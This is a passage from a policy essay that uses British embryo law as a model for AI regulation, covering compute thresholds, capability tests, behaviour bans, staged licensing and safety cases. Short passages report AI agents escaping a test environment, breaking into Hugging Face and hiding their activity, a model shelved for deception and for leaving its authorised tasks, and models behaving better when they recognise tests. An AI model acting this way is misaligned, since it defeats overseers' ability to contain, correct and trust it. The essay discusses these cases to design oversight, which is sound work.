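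The best-developed alternative is a 28-day limit. In the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2021, Sophia McCully of King's College London argued that changes before day 14 affect later development, so researchers cannot understand those changes without observing what follows. Better knowledge might lead to treatments that reduce the number of selective abortions. McCully also found it inconsistent that the law allows abortion well after 14 days, and research on the aborted tissue with consent, but forbids experiments on an embryo of the same age that was never meant to be implanted.

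The scientific part of this argument is stronger than the comparison with abortion. Researchers can learn something from miscarried embryos from about day 28, but development between days 15 and 28 is largely hidden, which is a sensible reason to set the limit at 28 days rather than, say, 40. Abortion law, however, has to weigh the interests of a pregnant woman, which are not at stake when embryos are kept in a laboratory dish. Elves and McGuinness report a similar view from the legal scholar Sally Sheldon, who thinks it is a mistake to treat the two issues as essentially the same.

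Other proposals are more cautious. One would add two or three days at a time, up to at least day 18. Scientists in an article discussed in The Niche's *Weekly reads* would accept a limit of 28 days or the closure of the neural tube, the structure that becomes the brain and spinal cord. Participants in the Nuffield workshop considered allowing only observation in the added period, or a shorter list of permitted purposes. All of these would keep a limit, but those that depend on a stage of development, or on a difference between watching and intervening, would also bring back the disputes that Warnock wanted to avoid.

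In *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule* (2021), the philosophers Blackshaw and Rodger replied that McCully had not engaged with the main reasons behind the limit. The Stanford lawyer Hank Greely had already considered in 2016 where else the line could go, and saw no later point that would be politically acceptable or, for most people, morally acceptable. Calum MacKellar of the Scottish Council on Human Bioethics objected that Britain cannot keep prohibiting embryo research while it is useless and legalising it once it becomes useful.

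MacKellar's objection applies to any fixed limit, including one for AI. If a government moves a limit the first time someone wants to cross it, the limit only ever reflected what was technically possible. The history since 2016 does not quite fit that description. Ten years after scientists came within a day or so of the limit, it has not moved, and Parliament cannot change it without a public argument. Parliament could decide after that argument that the benefits have grown, which is different from giving way, though opponents of embryo research may not see much difference in the result.

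In November 2024 the HFEA found evidence of support for extending the limit and recommended raising it to 28 days, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, said that researchers were increasingly able to sustain embryos beyond 14 days. The episode shows the value of writing the limit into statute, because the HFEA could have changed the figure itself if Parliament had left the decision to it.

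Ministers are likely to wait for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which is reviewing the rule with money from the Wellcome research foundation. In 2026 the Council confirmed that laboratories now destroy embryos at the limit because of the law and no longer because their methods fail. The Council does not aim to advocate a particular outcome. Its *Reviewing the 14-day rule* describes conversations with about 200 people from groups that medical research often misses, and a Citizens' Summit of 100 to 110 people who reflect the UK population. The participants discuss keeping, amending or removing the rule, but do not vote.

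The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue*, a web page updated on 3 December 2026, lets visitors explore three possible futures for the rule through nine fictional conversations, including one between a Christian father and daughter who disagree. The Council first planned to publish its findings in summer 2026 and later moved the date to autumn. Scientists are also growing embryo models, which are structures made from stem cells that resemble early embryos. These fall outside the Act's definition of an embryo, so a longer limit would not settle how to regulate them.

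### A compute threshold

Of the possible limits for AI, a compute threshold is most like a count of days. The size of a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the seconds they run, and the share of their capacity in use. At full capacity, a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips would take a little over three years to reach 10^26 operations. The developer knows these figures, and an inspector could check them against the data centre's logs, invoices and electricity bills.

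Counting operations is still harder than counting days. A developer may train a model, refine it in several more rounds and feed it text that another model wrote. The law would have to define which of this computing counts toward the limit, much as Parliament had to define when an embryo's 14 days begin, but competent drafters could do so.

The harder problem is that the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Suppose that a government sets a threshold at 10^26 operations because models of that size worry it, and that efficiency goes on improving at this rate:

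| Time since the law set the threshold | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 1,000 H100 chips at full capacity |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 3.2 years |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 months |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1 month |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 5 days |

After about 15 months, a developer could match the original model with fewer than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, the same tenfold reduction would take a little over two years.

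There are signs that a fixed limit on training compute would already miss some frontier models. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A ban on training above 10^26 operations would not have stopped those models, although they were among the ones a legislator would have wanted it to cover.

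California uses that figure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. On Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall outside the definition. Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

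The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 training operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can place a model trained with less compute in the same category because of its abilities, and it can amend the threshold as algorithms improve. Some of the Anthropic models that fall below California's threshold of 10^26 may therefore still exceed the European one.

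Neither law uses its threshold as a fixed limit. A company may cross it, but then takes on extra duties. This is a sensible use of a figure that goes out of date, because an error only means that some firms fill in forms needlessly while others avoid duties they should have. If crossing the threshold were punishable by prison, an error would either stop harmless work or give false assurance that dangerous work was banned.

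The 14-day limit that Parliament set in 1990 still marks the same stage of embryo development. Better techniques let scientists keep embryos alive for longer, but they don't make them develop faster. A compute limit written into law in 2026, by contrast, would correspond to quite different AI abilities by 2028.

Parliament could lower an AI threshold every year to keep pace. But as the table shows, after two years the law would cover anyone who could run a thousand H100s for a month, and the regulator would have far more organisations to watch, many of them with no interest in dangerous models. Parliament could instead leave the cap unchanged and accept that developers would get more out of the same allowance each year. That would still restrict the largest runs, which combine better algorithms with enormous computing power. A cap on compute therefore makes more sense as a way of buying time,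 with an expiry date, than as a permanent prohibition like the 14-day rule.

### A measured dangerous capability

If compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, the law could ban dangerous abilities directly. For example, it could ban anyone from keeping a model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Few people would dispute the reason for such a ban, and it would not go out of date as algorithms improved.

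Measurement is the weak point. If the limit were a 20% success rate on 50 test tasks, a model that succeeded at nine (18%) would be under it. With so few tasks, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to about 31%. The company would say that the model had passed, but the regulator would have reason to worry. More tasks would narrow the range but would not show whether the tasks resemble what a terrorist would actually do.

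Unlike a count of days, the result also depends on the tester. A model often does better with clearer instructions, more attempts, or access to search and other software. Someone may discover such an improvement months after the official test, and the unchanged model would then be over the limit. The regulator would probably also have to keep the most sensitive tasks secret so that developers could not train for them and criminals could not learn from them. Outsiders would then be unable to check its verdict.

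The Warnock committee could have based its limit on an embryo's capacity to feel pain, which matters morally in a way that a date does not. Warnock refused because people would argue about whether a particular embryo had that capacity. A limit based on what an AI model can do would invite the same argument, with much more money at stake.

Unlike a laboratory, a developer also cannot predict when it will reach such a limit. An embryologist on day 12 knows that two days remain, but a developer may not learn that a model has a dangerous ability until after training, when the model exists and someone could steal it. The ban would have to apply to keeping or using the model, and developers would need a duty to test at set points during training and to stop when a result came close to the limit. This margin would be the equivalent of the days that a pain-based rule would have subtracted.

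An AI statute could borrow the drafting of the 14-day rule to tie a dangerous ability to a number that people can check. The Act sets its limit at the appearance of the primitive streak, and deems the streak present after 14 days whether or not anyone can see it. An AI statute could likewise name an ability and deem a model to have it once the model passes a specified test or its training exceeds a specified amount of compute. The EU's presumption is similar, but developers may contest it. The 14-day rule is quick to enforce because it allows no such challenge.

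A presumption that nobody can contest can block harmless research. The loss is small for embryos, where researchers lose perhaps a day or two of work on one that develops slowly, but it might be large for AI. The developer of a large but harmless model, such as one built for weather forecasting, could lose the whole project. A criminal ban would be fairer if it relied on the test result and used compute only to decide who must take the test.

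### A ban on named behaviours

Some proposals would base the limit on what an AI system does. A law could list acts that no system may commit, such as copying itself to outside computers without permission, breaking into other people's systems or disabling the controls that let its operators shut it down. Investigators could often tell from logs whether a system had committed one of these acts, and the public would need no technical training to understand why they were banned.

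The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had done at least one of these things, which shows that current AI can already cross this limit. The incident also shows a problem with making the behaviour itself the crime. An embryologist who keeps an embryo to day 15 has either decided to do so or lost track of the date, but a company whose model escapes from a test may not have intended it. Parliament could punish the company anyway, which would encourage caution, but the penalty would come after the event. The law could not work like the 14-day rule, which a laboratory can always obey by stopping.

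The ban would work better if it applied to what people do after a model does something on the list. The law could make it an offence to keep running the model, except for a supervised investigation, more than a fixed number of hours after the company learns of the behaviour. The company could comply by switching the model off, and an inspector could check the timing from records, much as the HFEA's inspectors can check the age of an embryo. Companies might respond by looking less hard for bad behaviour, so the law would also need a duty to monitor. That monitoring would have to be good enough to detect concealed activity, because the offence depends on discovery and the agents in July tried to hide what they were doing.

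Lists also leave gaps, because legislators can name only the behaviours they have seen or imagined, and a capable system might cause serious harm in some other way. The 1990 Act has the same weakness in principle, but embryos develop through a known sequence of stages.

### AI that improves itself without human direction

The remaining candidate is a ban on letting AI build better AI with no person in charge. The worry is that each generation could design the next faster than people could check it, until nobody could intervene. People with very different views of AI could support such a ban for this reason, including those who mainly fear accidents and those who mainly fear the concentration of power in a few companies. Human control is also the first of the principles Burnham wants other countries to adopt.

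The phrase "without human direction" is hard to apply because human direction is a matter of degree. At one end, an engineer asks a model to write some code and checks the result. Further along, the model proposes experiments and a person chooses among them. At the far end, a system chooses the experiments, trains its successor and puts it to work without anyone deciding that it should. ControlAI's proposed ban on AI that develops other AI would cover much of this range, including current practice, whereas the 14-day rule did not stop any existing experiment in 1990.

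A narrower ban would cover only AI research done without human direction. It would need a visible sign of that direction, and the obvious one is a recorded approval by a named person. If the law required approval for every change, approval would soon become a formality, because someone who approves a thousand changes in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. Requiring it only for a few important decisions would be more practical. These could include starting a large training run or allowing a new model to work on its successor. A company makes such decisions rarely enough for a senior person to read the evidence, and an inspector could ask to see the signature, the evidence and a record of how long the person spent on it.

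Such a rule would share some of the weaknesses of a compute threshold. A system could make itself more capable through many small adjustments, or by writing better tools for itself, without starting a run big enough to need a signature. The rule on successors would cover some of these cases if the law defined "new model" broadly enough.

Like the 14-day rule in 1990, a ban on removing people entirely from directing AI research would be easy to obey when introduced. Companies still have people in that role, and one that objected would have to explain why it wanted to remove them. AISI's letter suggests that this period will be short, because AI already appears to be speeding up its own development. Embryologists took 26 years after the Act to come close to their limit. Parliament probably has much less time to set a limit for AI while it is still easy to obey.

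## Judging each application below the limit

The 14-day rule does not restrict what scientists may do with an embryo before day 14. If it were the only law, a company could use week-old embryos to test cosmetics, so Parliament made the HFEA judge each research project separately. An AI law with a few fixed limits would also need a way to judge the work that those limits allow.

### Two tests of necessity

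A research project has to pass two tests in Schedule 2 of the 1990 Act. The first concerns its purpose. The work must appear to the HFEA to be "necessary or desirable" for at least one of eight aims:

- increasing knowledge about serious disease;
- developing treatments for serious disease;
- finding the causes of other conditions present from birth;
- advancing the treatment of infertility;
- finding the causes of miscarriage;
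- improving contraception;
- detecting genetic abnormalities in embryos before implantation;
- increasing knowledge about how embryos develop.

Work also qualifies if it could produce knowledge that might later serve either of the first two aims, and ministers can add further aims by regulation.

Under the second test, the HFEA must be satisfied that the use of embryos "is necessary for the purposes of the research", not just desirable, so a scientist who could learn the same thing from mice or stem cells cannot get a licence.

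The first test is easy to pass, since almost any competent study of an embryo adds to knowledge about how embryos develop. The second is stricter, because the applicant must explain why no less contentious method would work.

A five-day-old embryo in a dish poses no danger to the public, so under both tests the HFEA decides whether the aim justifies using up something the law treats as special. Most proposals for licensing AI start from danger instead. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, a company gets approval by showing that its model meets a list of safety requirements. A regulator that looked only at safety would treat a model for finding new antibiotics the same as an equally dangerous model for writing advertisements. Drug regulators already weigh purpose and danger together, and accept worse side effects from a cancer drug than from a headache pill.

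### How the HFEA approved gene editing

In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, made the first British request to edit the genes of human embryos, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *HFEA decides in favour of genetic editing application*. The HFEA had first licensed the project in 2005, to study early embryos and the stem cells grown from them. Niakan applied to renew the licence, which was due to expire in March 2016, and to add CRISPR/Cas9, a technique that cuts DNA at a chosen place and can disable a single gene. Researchers can then learn what the gene does from what goes wrong without it.

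The minutes and inspection report in the HFEA's *Licence Committee* (2016) show each step of the decision. Two outside experts reviewed the application, and both asked for more information. One doubted that the team could get enough embryos at the earliest stage, when the editing would work best, and declined to support the project. The other questioned whether the experiments used as few embryos as possible. One reviewer also suggested RNA interference, which reduces a gene's activity without cutting the DNA. Niakan answered both reviewers in writing.

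Two inspectors had visited the laboratory on 20 October 2015. They found that the team did not yet have approval from a research ethics committee for the new work, and that an incubator in a shared room had no lock. They also reported that the team had received 736 embryos over the three years of the licence and thawed 367, of which 118 were good enough for research.

Four members of the Licence Committee, including a bishop, decided the case on 14 January 2016 with a legal adviser present. They accepted that the team needed human embryos, because some of the genes it wanted to study are not active in mouse embryos at the same stage of development and stem cells cannot reproduce everything that happens in an embryo. They judged CRISPR more promising than the alternatives. They noted that the team had estimated how many embryos it would need for each stage of the research, and would begin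 the next only if the earlier results justified it.

The committee decided not to take the possible shortage of embryos into account. The HFEA had to judge whether the research was justified, and justified research can still fail. An AI regulator would do well to show the same restraint, since companies are better placed than officials to judge whether a model will work or sell.

The missing ethics approval was harder to deal with, because the ethics committee had at first told the team to wait for the HFEA. The Licence Committee renewed the licence for three years on condition that the team got ethics approval and sent the HFEA evidence of it before starting any of the new work. The HFEA announced the decision on 1 February, and Medical Xpress' *Britain allows first genetic modification of embryos* (2016) reported that the decision raised fears of "designer babies".

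Niakan's application succeeded, but applicants who face refusal have several protections. The committee's procedure, which dates from 2009 and now forms part of the HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026), normally lets the applicant comment on the inspector's recommendation before the committee sees it. A committee inclined to refuse must send the applicant a notice and allow 28 days for a reply. A different committee then hears any objections. Its members are neither HFEA board members nor staff, according to the HFEA's *Our Authority committees and panels*. The applicant can also go to an appeals committee, which makes a fresh decision.

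Under the same rules, refusing a licence is easier than revoking one. An applicant who receives notice of a refusal has to show that refusing would be wrong, but an inspector who wants to revoke a licence has to prove the case for revoking it. Members may not abstain, and the chair has no casting vote, so a tied vote defeats a new application but leaves an existing licence in force.

The committee must also record its reasons in the minutes, including, for a research licence, why it was satisfied that the project needed embryos. If it rejects an adviser's advice, it must explain why. A critic of the Crick decision can therefore point to the finding that seems mistaken.

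### How one decision guides the next

The HFEA has far more precedents on testing embryos for inherited disease than on research. Under the Act, it can authorise such a test only if people with the abnormality face a significant risk of a serious disability, illness or other medical condition. Parliament did not define "serious", so the HFEA's Statutory Approvals Committee has to decide what counts.

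The committee works through the questions in the HFEA's *SAC decision trees* (2025). Members first check that the condition is not already on the approved list. They then consider the risk that an embryo will have the abnormality, the risk that a person who has it will become ill, and how serious the illness would be. They must give reasons for their answers. An independent reviewer advises on each application, and Genetic Alliance, which represents patients, reports on what it is like to live with the condition.

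Once the committee approves a condition, a clinic licensed to test embryos for single-gene disorders (PGT-M) can use the test for other patients too. The HFEA's *Approved PGT-M and PTT conditions* puts the number of approved conditions at over 2,000. Earlier decisions also help the committee judge new conditions. In one case, the committee considering a rare disorder of sexual development had HFEA minutes from 2010 on a similar disorder.

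These precedents are not binding. In the Crick case, the legal adviser told the committee that it was free to refuse the renewal but would have a greater duty to give reasons if it departed from earlier decisions. The HFEA can also remove conditions from the list. According to its *Authority papers* (2025), it reviews the list every five or six years, partly because a new treatment on the National Health Service may have made a condition less serious.

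The HFEA is more cautious with mitochondrial donation, the treatment ministers allowed in 2015 as an exception to the ban on altered DNA. The committee must approve each patient individually and consider whether ordinary embryo testing would work instead. It had approved 35 patients by July 2025, according to Law & Religion UK's *Mitochondrial donation treatment* (2025).

An AI regulator could make the same distinction, examining the first models with a new ability one at a time and writing general rules once it had learned enough. An inherited condition causes much the same illness from one family to another, but two models of the same size may have quite different abilities, so it would be safer to set precedents on safeguards and standards of evidence than on kinds of model. If the regulator had accepted a method of isolating a test network from the internet, for example, the next company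 could use that method without having to justify it again.

Precedent can also loosen a standard. Medical Xpress (2022) described a case in which a family's condition fell short of Japan's severity standard. Arguments over the case eventually led Japan to revise the standard, and some people worried that the change would lead to testing for conditions that do not threaten life. Each approval makes the next similar request harder to refuse, though regulators should learn from cases and Japan's revision may well have been right.

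### An application to train a new model

Suppose a company applies to train a model with five times as much computing power as its last one. It says the model will help chemists find new medicines by reading the scientific literature, proposing experiments and running them on laboratory robots. The regulator has HFEA-style powers, and Parliament's list of approved purposes includes medical research.

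The purpose test would be hard to apply to AI. An HFEA licence holder may not use an embryo donated for one project in any other. Under a similar condition, a company could not sell a model licensed for one purpose as a general assistant, though it might depend on those sales to recover its costs. It would therefore prefer to describe its purpose as "general assistance", which would cover almost anything. Parliament would have to choose between a short list of purposes that blocks most commercial models and a long list that blocks hardly any.

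The necessity test would be more useful if the regulator applied it to the dangerous parts of the project. In the Crick case, the committee considered whether the team needed CRISPR and how many embryos it would use. An AI committee could consider whether a model for chemists needs detailed papers on making viruses more infectious, whether the robots have to run without a person approving each experiment, and whether a smaller model would do. The company might have good answers, but if it didn't, the committee could license the project without those parts.

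The company would also submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim might be that nobody outside the company will come to serious harm while it trains and tests the model. The company would break this down into smaller claims that a reviewer could attack separately:

- The model is unlikely to be able to help an untrained person make a weapon. The evidence would be test results from earlier models.
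- If the model turns out to be more capable than expected, it cannot leave the test network and thieves cannot copy its weights. The evidence would be the network's design and the results of hiring outsiders to break in.
- If something goes wrong, staff will notice and stop the run. The evidence would be monitoring records and a rehearsal of the shutdown.

Two outside experts would review the case, and inspectors would visit. Just as an inspector at an embryo lab might check that the incubator locks, these inspectors could check who has access to the weights, whether the test network is cut off from the internet, and whether the executive named on the licence can halt the run. Such an inspection might have caught the weakness that let OpenAI's agents out of their test environment in July 2026, but the inspectors would have had to think of the same way out as the agents did.

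If the committee approved the project, it could require the company to let outside testers examine the model before anyone used it for real work, to report any attempt by the model to get round its controls, and to seek fresh permission before connecting it to the robots. The last condition resembles the one on the Crick licence. The company could start the uncontroversial work while the committee waited for evidence about the rest.

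The committee could reasonably refuse a licence if the safety case rested on a claim that nobody could check, if the named executive lacked real authority, or if the company had broken the conditions of an earlier licence. It would publish its reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker or a competitor, as the HFEA leaves out details that could identify patients. The company could then appeal to people who had no part in the decision.

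### When nobody knows what the model will do

The decision in this example is much harder if the new model might have abilities that none of its predecessors had. The committee has to decide before training, when there is no model to test. Test results from earlier models are a weak guide, because the company wants a bigger model in the hope that it will do new things.

Embryo researchers, like AI developers, don't know their results in advance. But the HFEA knew that the worst likely outcome of Niakan's project was that embryos would be destroyed and the team would learn little. The law already allowed embryos to be destroyed in justified research. With a new AI model, the unknown result may itself be dangerous. A committee that licenses such a model is therefore mainly judging how well the company can contain whatever it produces.

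The committee could also license the work in stages, just as Niakan's team planned its experiments in stages. The company might have to pause after 10%, 25% and 50% of the planned computing, test the unfinished model and report the results. The licence would state which results would end the run. A company that could not name any such result should not get a licence, because the committee would have nothing to enforce.

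A company should need a new permission at each stage of a run, at least for models that go well beyond anything the regulator has seen. Suppose that four committee members split evenly on the results at the halfway point. Under the HFEA's voting rule, the tie would stop the run if the company needed a new permission to continue, but would let it go on if the committee were voting on whether to revoke a permission for the whole run. Requiring a new permission would also put the burden of proof on the company rather than the regulator.

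Staged licensing has weaknesses. An unfinished model may give little warning of what the finished one can do, and in this example half of the computing comes after the last pause. Each pause would also cost money, so the committee would feel pressure to keep it short. The company should also need permission for large changes after training, such as giving the model new tools, though "large" would be hard to define.

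### Judging the evidence

The HFEA's system depends on its experts largely agreeing about the science. Niakan's reviewers disagreed with parts of the plan, but evidence could settle the questions they raised, such as whether the embryos would survive freezing and thawing. Inspectors discussed the thawing problem with the clinic that supplied the embryos. The committee could also rely on earlier experiments showing how human embryos differ from mouse embryos.

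AI evaluation is a much younger field. Experts can agree on a model's score and still disagree about whether it is any guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it than in ordinary use.

Test results are more useful for refusing a licence than for granting one. If testers get a model to design a working cyberattack, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, the model may lack the ability or they may not have found the right way to bring it out. A committee should therefore treat a dangerous result as strong evidence and a reassuring one as weak evidence, and give more weight to safeguards that inspectors can check.

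Someone has to decide whether to go ahead however poor the evidence is, and at present the company decides for itself. A sceptic could fairly reply that a licence would only give official approval to guesswork, but the company's own decision relies on the same evidence.

### When a company refuses itself

OpenAI made such a decision in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

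This is evidence for leaving decisions to developers. OpenAI ran the tests, disliked the results and held back a product it could legally have sold. A public committee would probably have known less about the model than OpenAI's staff did.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 under its own standards, which it can change, and a rival with the same results could have released its model. A committee would have applied one standard to both companies. It would also have had the minutes on GPT-6.1 when OpenAI applied to release GPT-6.2, and would have had to explain in public why the second model passed when the first had not. If the licence covered internal use, the committee could also have set conditions on how OpenAI used GPT-6.1 in-house, which a decision about release does not address.

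A committee might also make companies less candid. OpenAI's staff had good reason to look hard for faults while the results were for the company's own use. If a company could lose its licence over a bad result, managers might prefer not to run the test. The 1990 Act makes it an offence to give false information knowingly or recklessly to obtain a licence, but the offence would not cover a company that chose not to look. An AI law would have to require certain tests and let outsiders run some of them.

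### Why the limit and the committee need each other

The fixed limits in the Act made the gene-editing decision easier. Many people feared that the research would lead to designer babies, but the committee did not have to decide whether gene-edited babies would be acceptable, because the Act already prohibited placing an edited embryo in a woman. The committee recorded that the project would never do this or keep an embryo past the legal limit, and could then concentrate on whether the research was worth doing. Without those bans, four committee members would have had to settle a question that belonged to Parliament.

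The committee's judgement also makes the limit more acceptable. A limit alone is crude because it treats a study of miscarriage and a test of cosmetics alike, as long as both stop in time. People who are uneasy about embryo research may tolerate it up to day 14 partly because someone checks that each project has a good reason. Without this check, Parliament would face pressure to set a much lower limit to keep out the worst uses.

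Case-by-case judgement on its own tends to drift. Suppose an AI committee approves any model that is no more than 10% riskier than the last one it approved. No single decision looks reckless, but after ten approvals the accepted risk can reach about two and a half times its original level. Real committees don't measure risk so neatly, which makes the drift harder to notice. A fixed limit would stop it at some point, even if the next small step seemed reasonable.

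An AI committee could set its own ceiling, but that would be weaker than a limit in statute. The Crick committee's legal adviser explained that a licensing committee may depart from its earlier decisions if it gives good enough reasons, so a later committee could raise the ceiling.

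## Principles in the statute, technical judgement with the regulator

Where lawmakers put a rule determines who can change it later. British embryo law has divided its rules between Parliament, ministers and the HFEA since 1990, with mixed results.

### Four levels of rule

The Act is the top level, and it contains the 14-day rule and the aims that can justify embryo research. Both Houses of Parliament debate a bill clause by clause and can amend it. Once it becomes an Act, in most cases only another Act can change it.

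The next level is regulations, which ministers write under powers in the Act. Parliament can usually accept or reject them but not amend them. Both Houses had to approve the mitochondrial donation regulations of 2015, so Parliament accepted the exception and the techniques, and the HFEA decides individual cases.

Licence conditions are the third level. They bind every licence holder, and the HFEA can add to them. However, as the HFEA explained in its 2023 reform proposals, a single clinic can challenge a change to the standard conditions through the same slow appeals process that it would use to defend its own licence. The change cannot take effect anywhere in the country until that process ends, so the risk of a challenge can deter the HFEA from making a rule that nearly everyone accepts.

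The Code of Practice is the easiest to change, because a revision needs the health secretary's approval but no vote in Parliament. Ignoring the Code is not in itself an offence, but the HFEA can take it into account when it decides on a clinic's licence. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, has recommended making some parts of the Code directly enforceable.

### How guidance reduced multiple births

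The HFEA regards twins and triplets as the biggest health risk of IVF, for both mothers and babies. They usually result from a clinic placing more than one embryo in the woman to improve the chance that at least one survives. Multiple births fell from about 23% of IVF births in 2007 to about 5% in 2021.

Parliament did not ban the transfer of several embryos. The HFEA set targets for clinics, issued guidance on when to transfer a single embryo, and worked with professional bodies and patient groups to change normal practice. A ban would have been worse because it would have stopped doctors from transferring two embryos when that was reasonable, as it may be for an older patient whose embryos are unlikely to survive.

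The HFEA doesn't deserve all the credit, because rising success rates meant that clinics gave up less by following the guidance. The average birth rate for each fresh embryo transferred rose from 8% in 1991 to 22% in 2021. At the 1991 rate, transferring two embryos gave roughly a 15% chance of at least one baby, so a single embryo in 2021 offered a better chance than two had thirty years earlier.

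The programme also had a gap, since the HFEA says it has no power to deal directly with the few clinics whose multiple birth rates remain high. Those clinics barely affect the national average, but one lax AI developer could cause a disaster. If nineteen developers protected their models from theft and the twentieth did not, the average would look excellent, but someone could still steal a dangerous model. Guidance therefore suits harms that add up across many ordinary cases, while a precaution against a single disaster needs to be a binding condition.

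### The cloned embryo that was not an embryo

The HFEA can use its delegated powers only within the scope of the Act, which depends on the Act's definitions. The 1990 Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". This seemed safe at the time because nobody knew how to make a human embryo without fertilisation.

Scientists then developed cell nuclear replacement, the method that produced Dolly the sheep. They replace an egg's nucleus with one from an ordinary body cell, then prompt the egg to develop without fertilisation. The drafters had tried to ban cloning, but they described a different method. The Progress Educational Trust's *Never mind the law on cloning* explains that the Act prohibited replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo, whereas the new technique used an egg.

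The Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed the government's plan to license research on cloned embryos, went to court to argue that a cloned embryo was not an embryo under the Act. In *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)* (2001), Mr Justice Crane read the definition literally and agreed. On that reading, a scientist needed no licence to make a cloned embryo, the 14-day rule did not apply, and nothing in the Act stopped a doctor from placing the embryo in a woman. Ministers rushed through a bill to ban reproductive cloning. According to Hansard, Parliament's official record, it completed its passage on 29 November 2001, two weeks after the ruling.

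The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in January 2002, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the reversal in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003). The law lords used purposive interpretation, which means reading a statute in the light of what Parliament was trying to achieve. They concluded that Parliament had wanted to protect live human embryos created outside the body, however they were created. The words about fertilisation described when protection began and did not limit which embryos had it. Lord Bingham compared the problem to an earlier case in which a judge had accepted a tape recording as a "document". Lord Steyn added that courts generally treat Acts as "always speaking", so judges can apply them to conditions that Parliament never saw.

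The Progress Educational Trust's comment on the case, *Shoddy judgement from law lords*, disputed this account of Parliament's purpose. It argued that Parliament had known about cloning in 1990 and had made it a crime, so its purpose was plainly to ban the practice. The objection is reasonable, because a judge can describe an Act's purpose broadly, as regulating embryos, or narrowly, as stopping cloning, and the outcome of a case can depend on which description the judge chooses. But Parliament's wording made the narrow purpose difficult to carry out, and the ruling did at least put cloned embryos under the HFEA's control.

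### Testing an embryo to save a brother

The second case was about how much Parliament had left to the HFEA. Raj and Shahana Hashmi had a son, Zain, with the blood disorder beta thalassaemia major. They wanted doctors to test IVF embryos and choose one whose tissue matched Zain's, so that blood from the new baby's umbilical cord could treat Zain. The HFEA agreed to license this. Josephine Quintavalle, who ran the campaign group Comment on Reproductive Ethics, argued that it had no power to do so.

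The High Court sided with Quintavalle in *Regina (Quintavalle) v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* (2002). The Act let the HFEA license activities that were necessary or desirable to help a woman carry a child, and the judge held that matching tissue for a sibling did not serve that purpose. The Court of Appeal overturned the decision, and in 2005 five law lords unanimously upheld the HFEA's power to license tissue matching.

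The law lords' reasoning applied well beyond the Hashmis' case. Clinics could test whether an embryo was "suitable", and Lord Hoffmann held that Parliament had left the HFEA to decide what that meant. *Law lords give the go ahead for creation of "saviour siblings"* (Dyer, 2005) reported that he thought this discretion covered even choosing a child's sex for social reasons, although the HFEA was unlikely to allow it. Lord Brown said that Parliament "would surely act at once" if the HFEA did.

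The HFEA had meanwhile changed its own policy on tissue typing. At first it allowed the procedure only when doctors were also testing the embryo for an inherited disease, as in the Hashmis' case. This excluded the Whitaker family, who wanted tissue typing alone. The Progress Educational Trust's *HFEA allow PGD for HLA tissue typing* records that the HFEA later decided to treat the two cases alike. No scientific finding could settle whether a couple may choose an embryo solely to benefit another child, so the regulator was making a moral decision for the country.

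In 2008 Parliament decided for itself which embryo tests to allow. Cherkassky notes in *Quintavalle* that the amended Act lists the only purposes for which a clinic may test an embryo, including tissue typing for a sibling. Parliament therefore kept the HFEA's decision to allow tissue typing but reduced the regulator's discretion over testing.

### What judges cannot rescue

Embryo models, grown from stem cells, may be the next test of the definition, since the Act does not yet cover them. An article for the Progress Educational Trust by the chair of a Nuffield Council on Bioethics working group sets out three ways that could change. The HFEA could adopt a wider definition of an embryo, a court could decide that an advanced model fits the ordinary meaning of the word, or ministers could change the definition by regulation. Nobody knows which will happen first, and the change could come too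 late to prevent unethical work or so early that it stops useful work.

A court that repeated the reasoning of 2003 might do harm, because it could only decide whether an embryo model is an embryo. If it decided that it is, the whole Act would apply, including the 14-day rule and the criminal penalties. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics warned in 2026 that a similar legal interpretation had effectively halted embryo model research in Australia. It recommends three amendments to the British Act: a statement that embryo models are legally distinct from embryos, a ban on placing them in a woman or an animal, and a supervised trial scheme in which regulators can work out what further rules they need. For now, researchers have a voluntary code, under which an oversight committee is meant to set a time limit for each project.

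Online fertility services are outside the Act because they leave the restricted steps, such as egg collection and embryo transfer, to licensed clinics. The HFEA found some of them publishing their own success rates and charging an "HFEA regulatory fee", though it does not regulate them.

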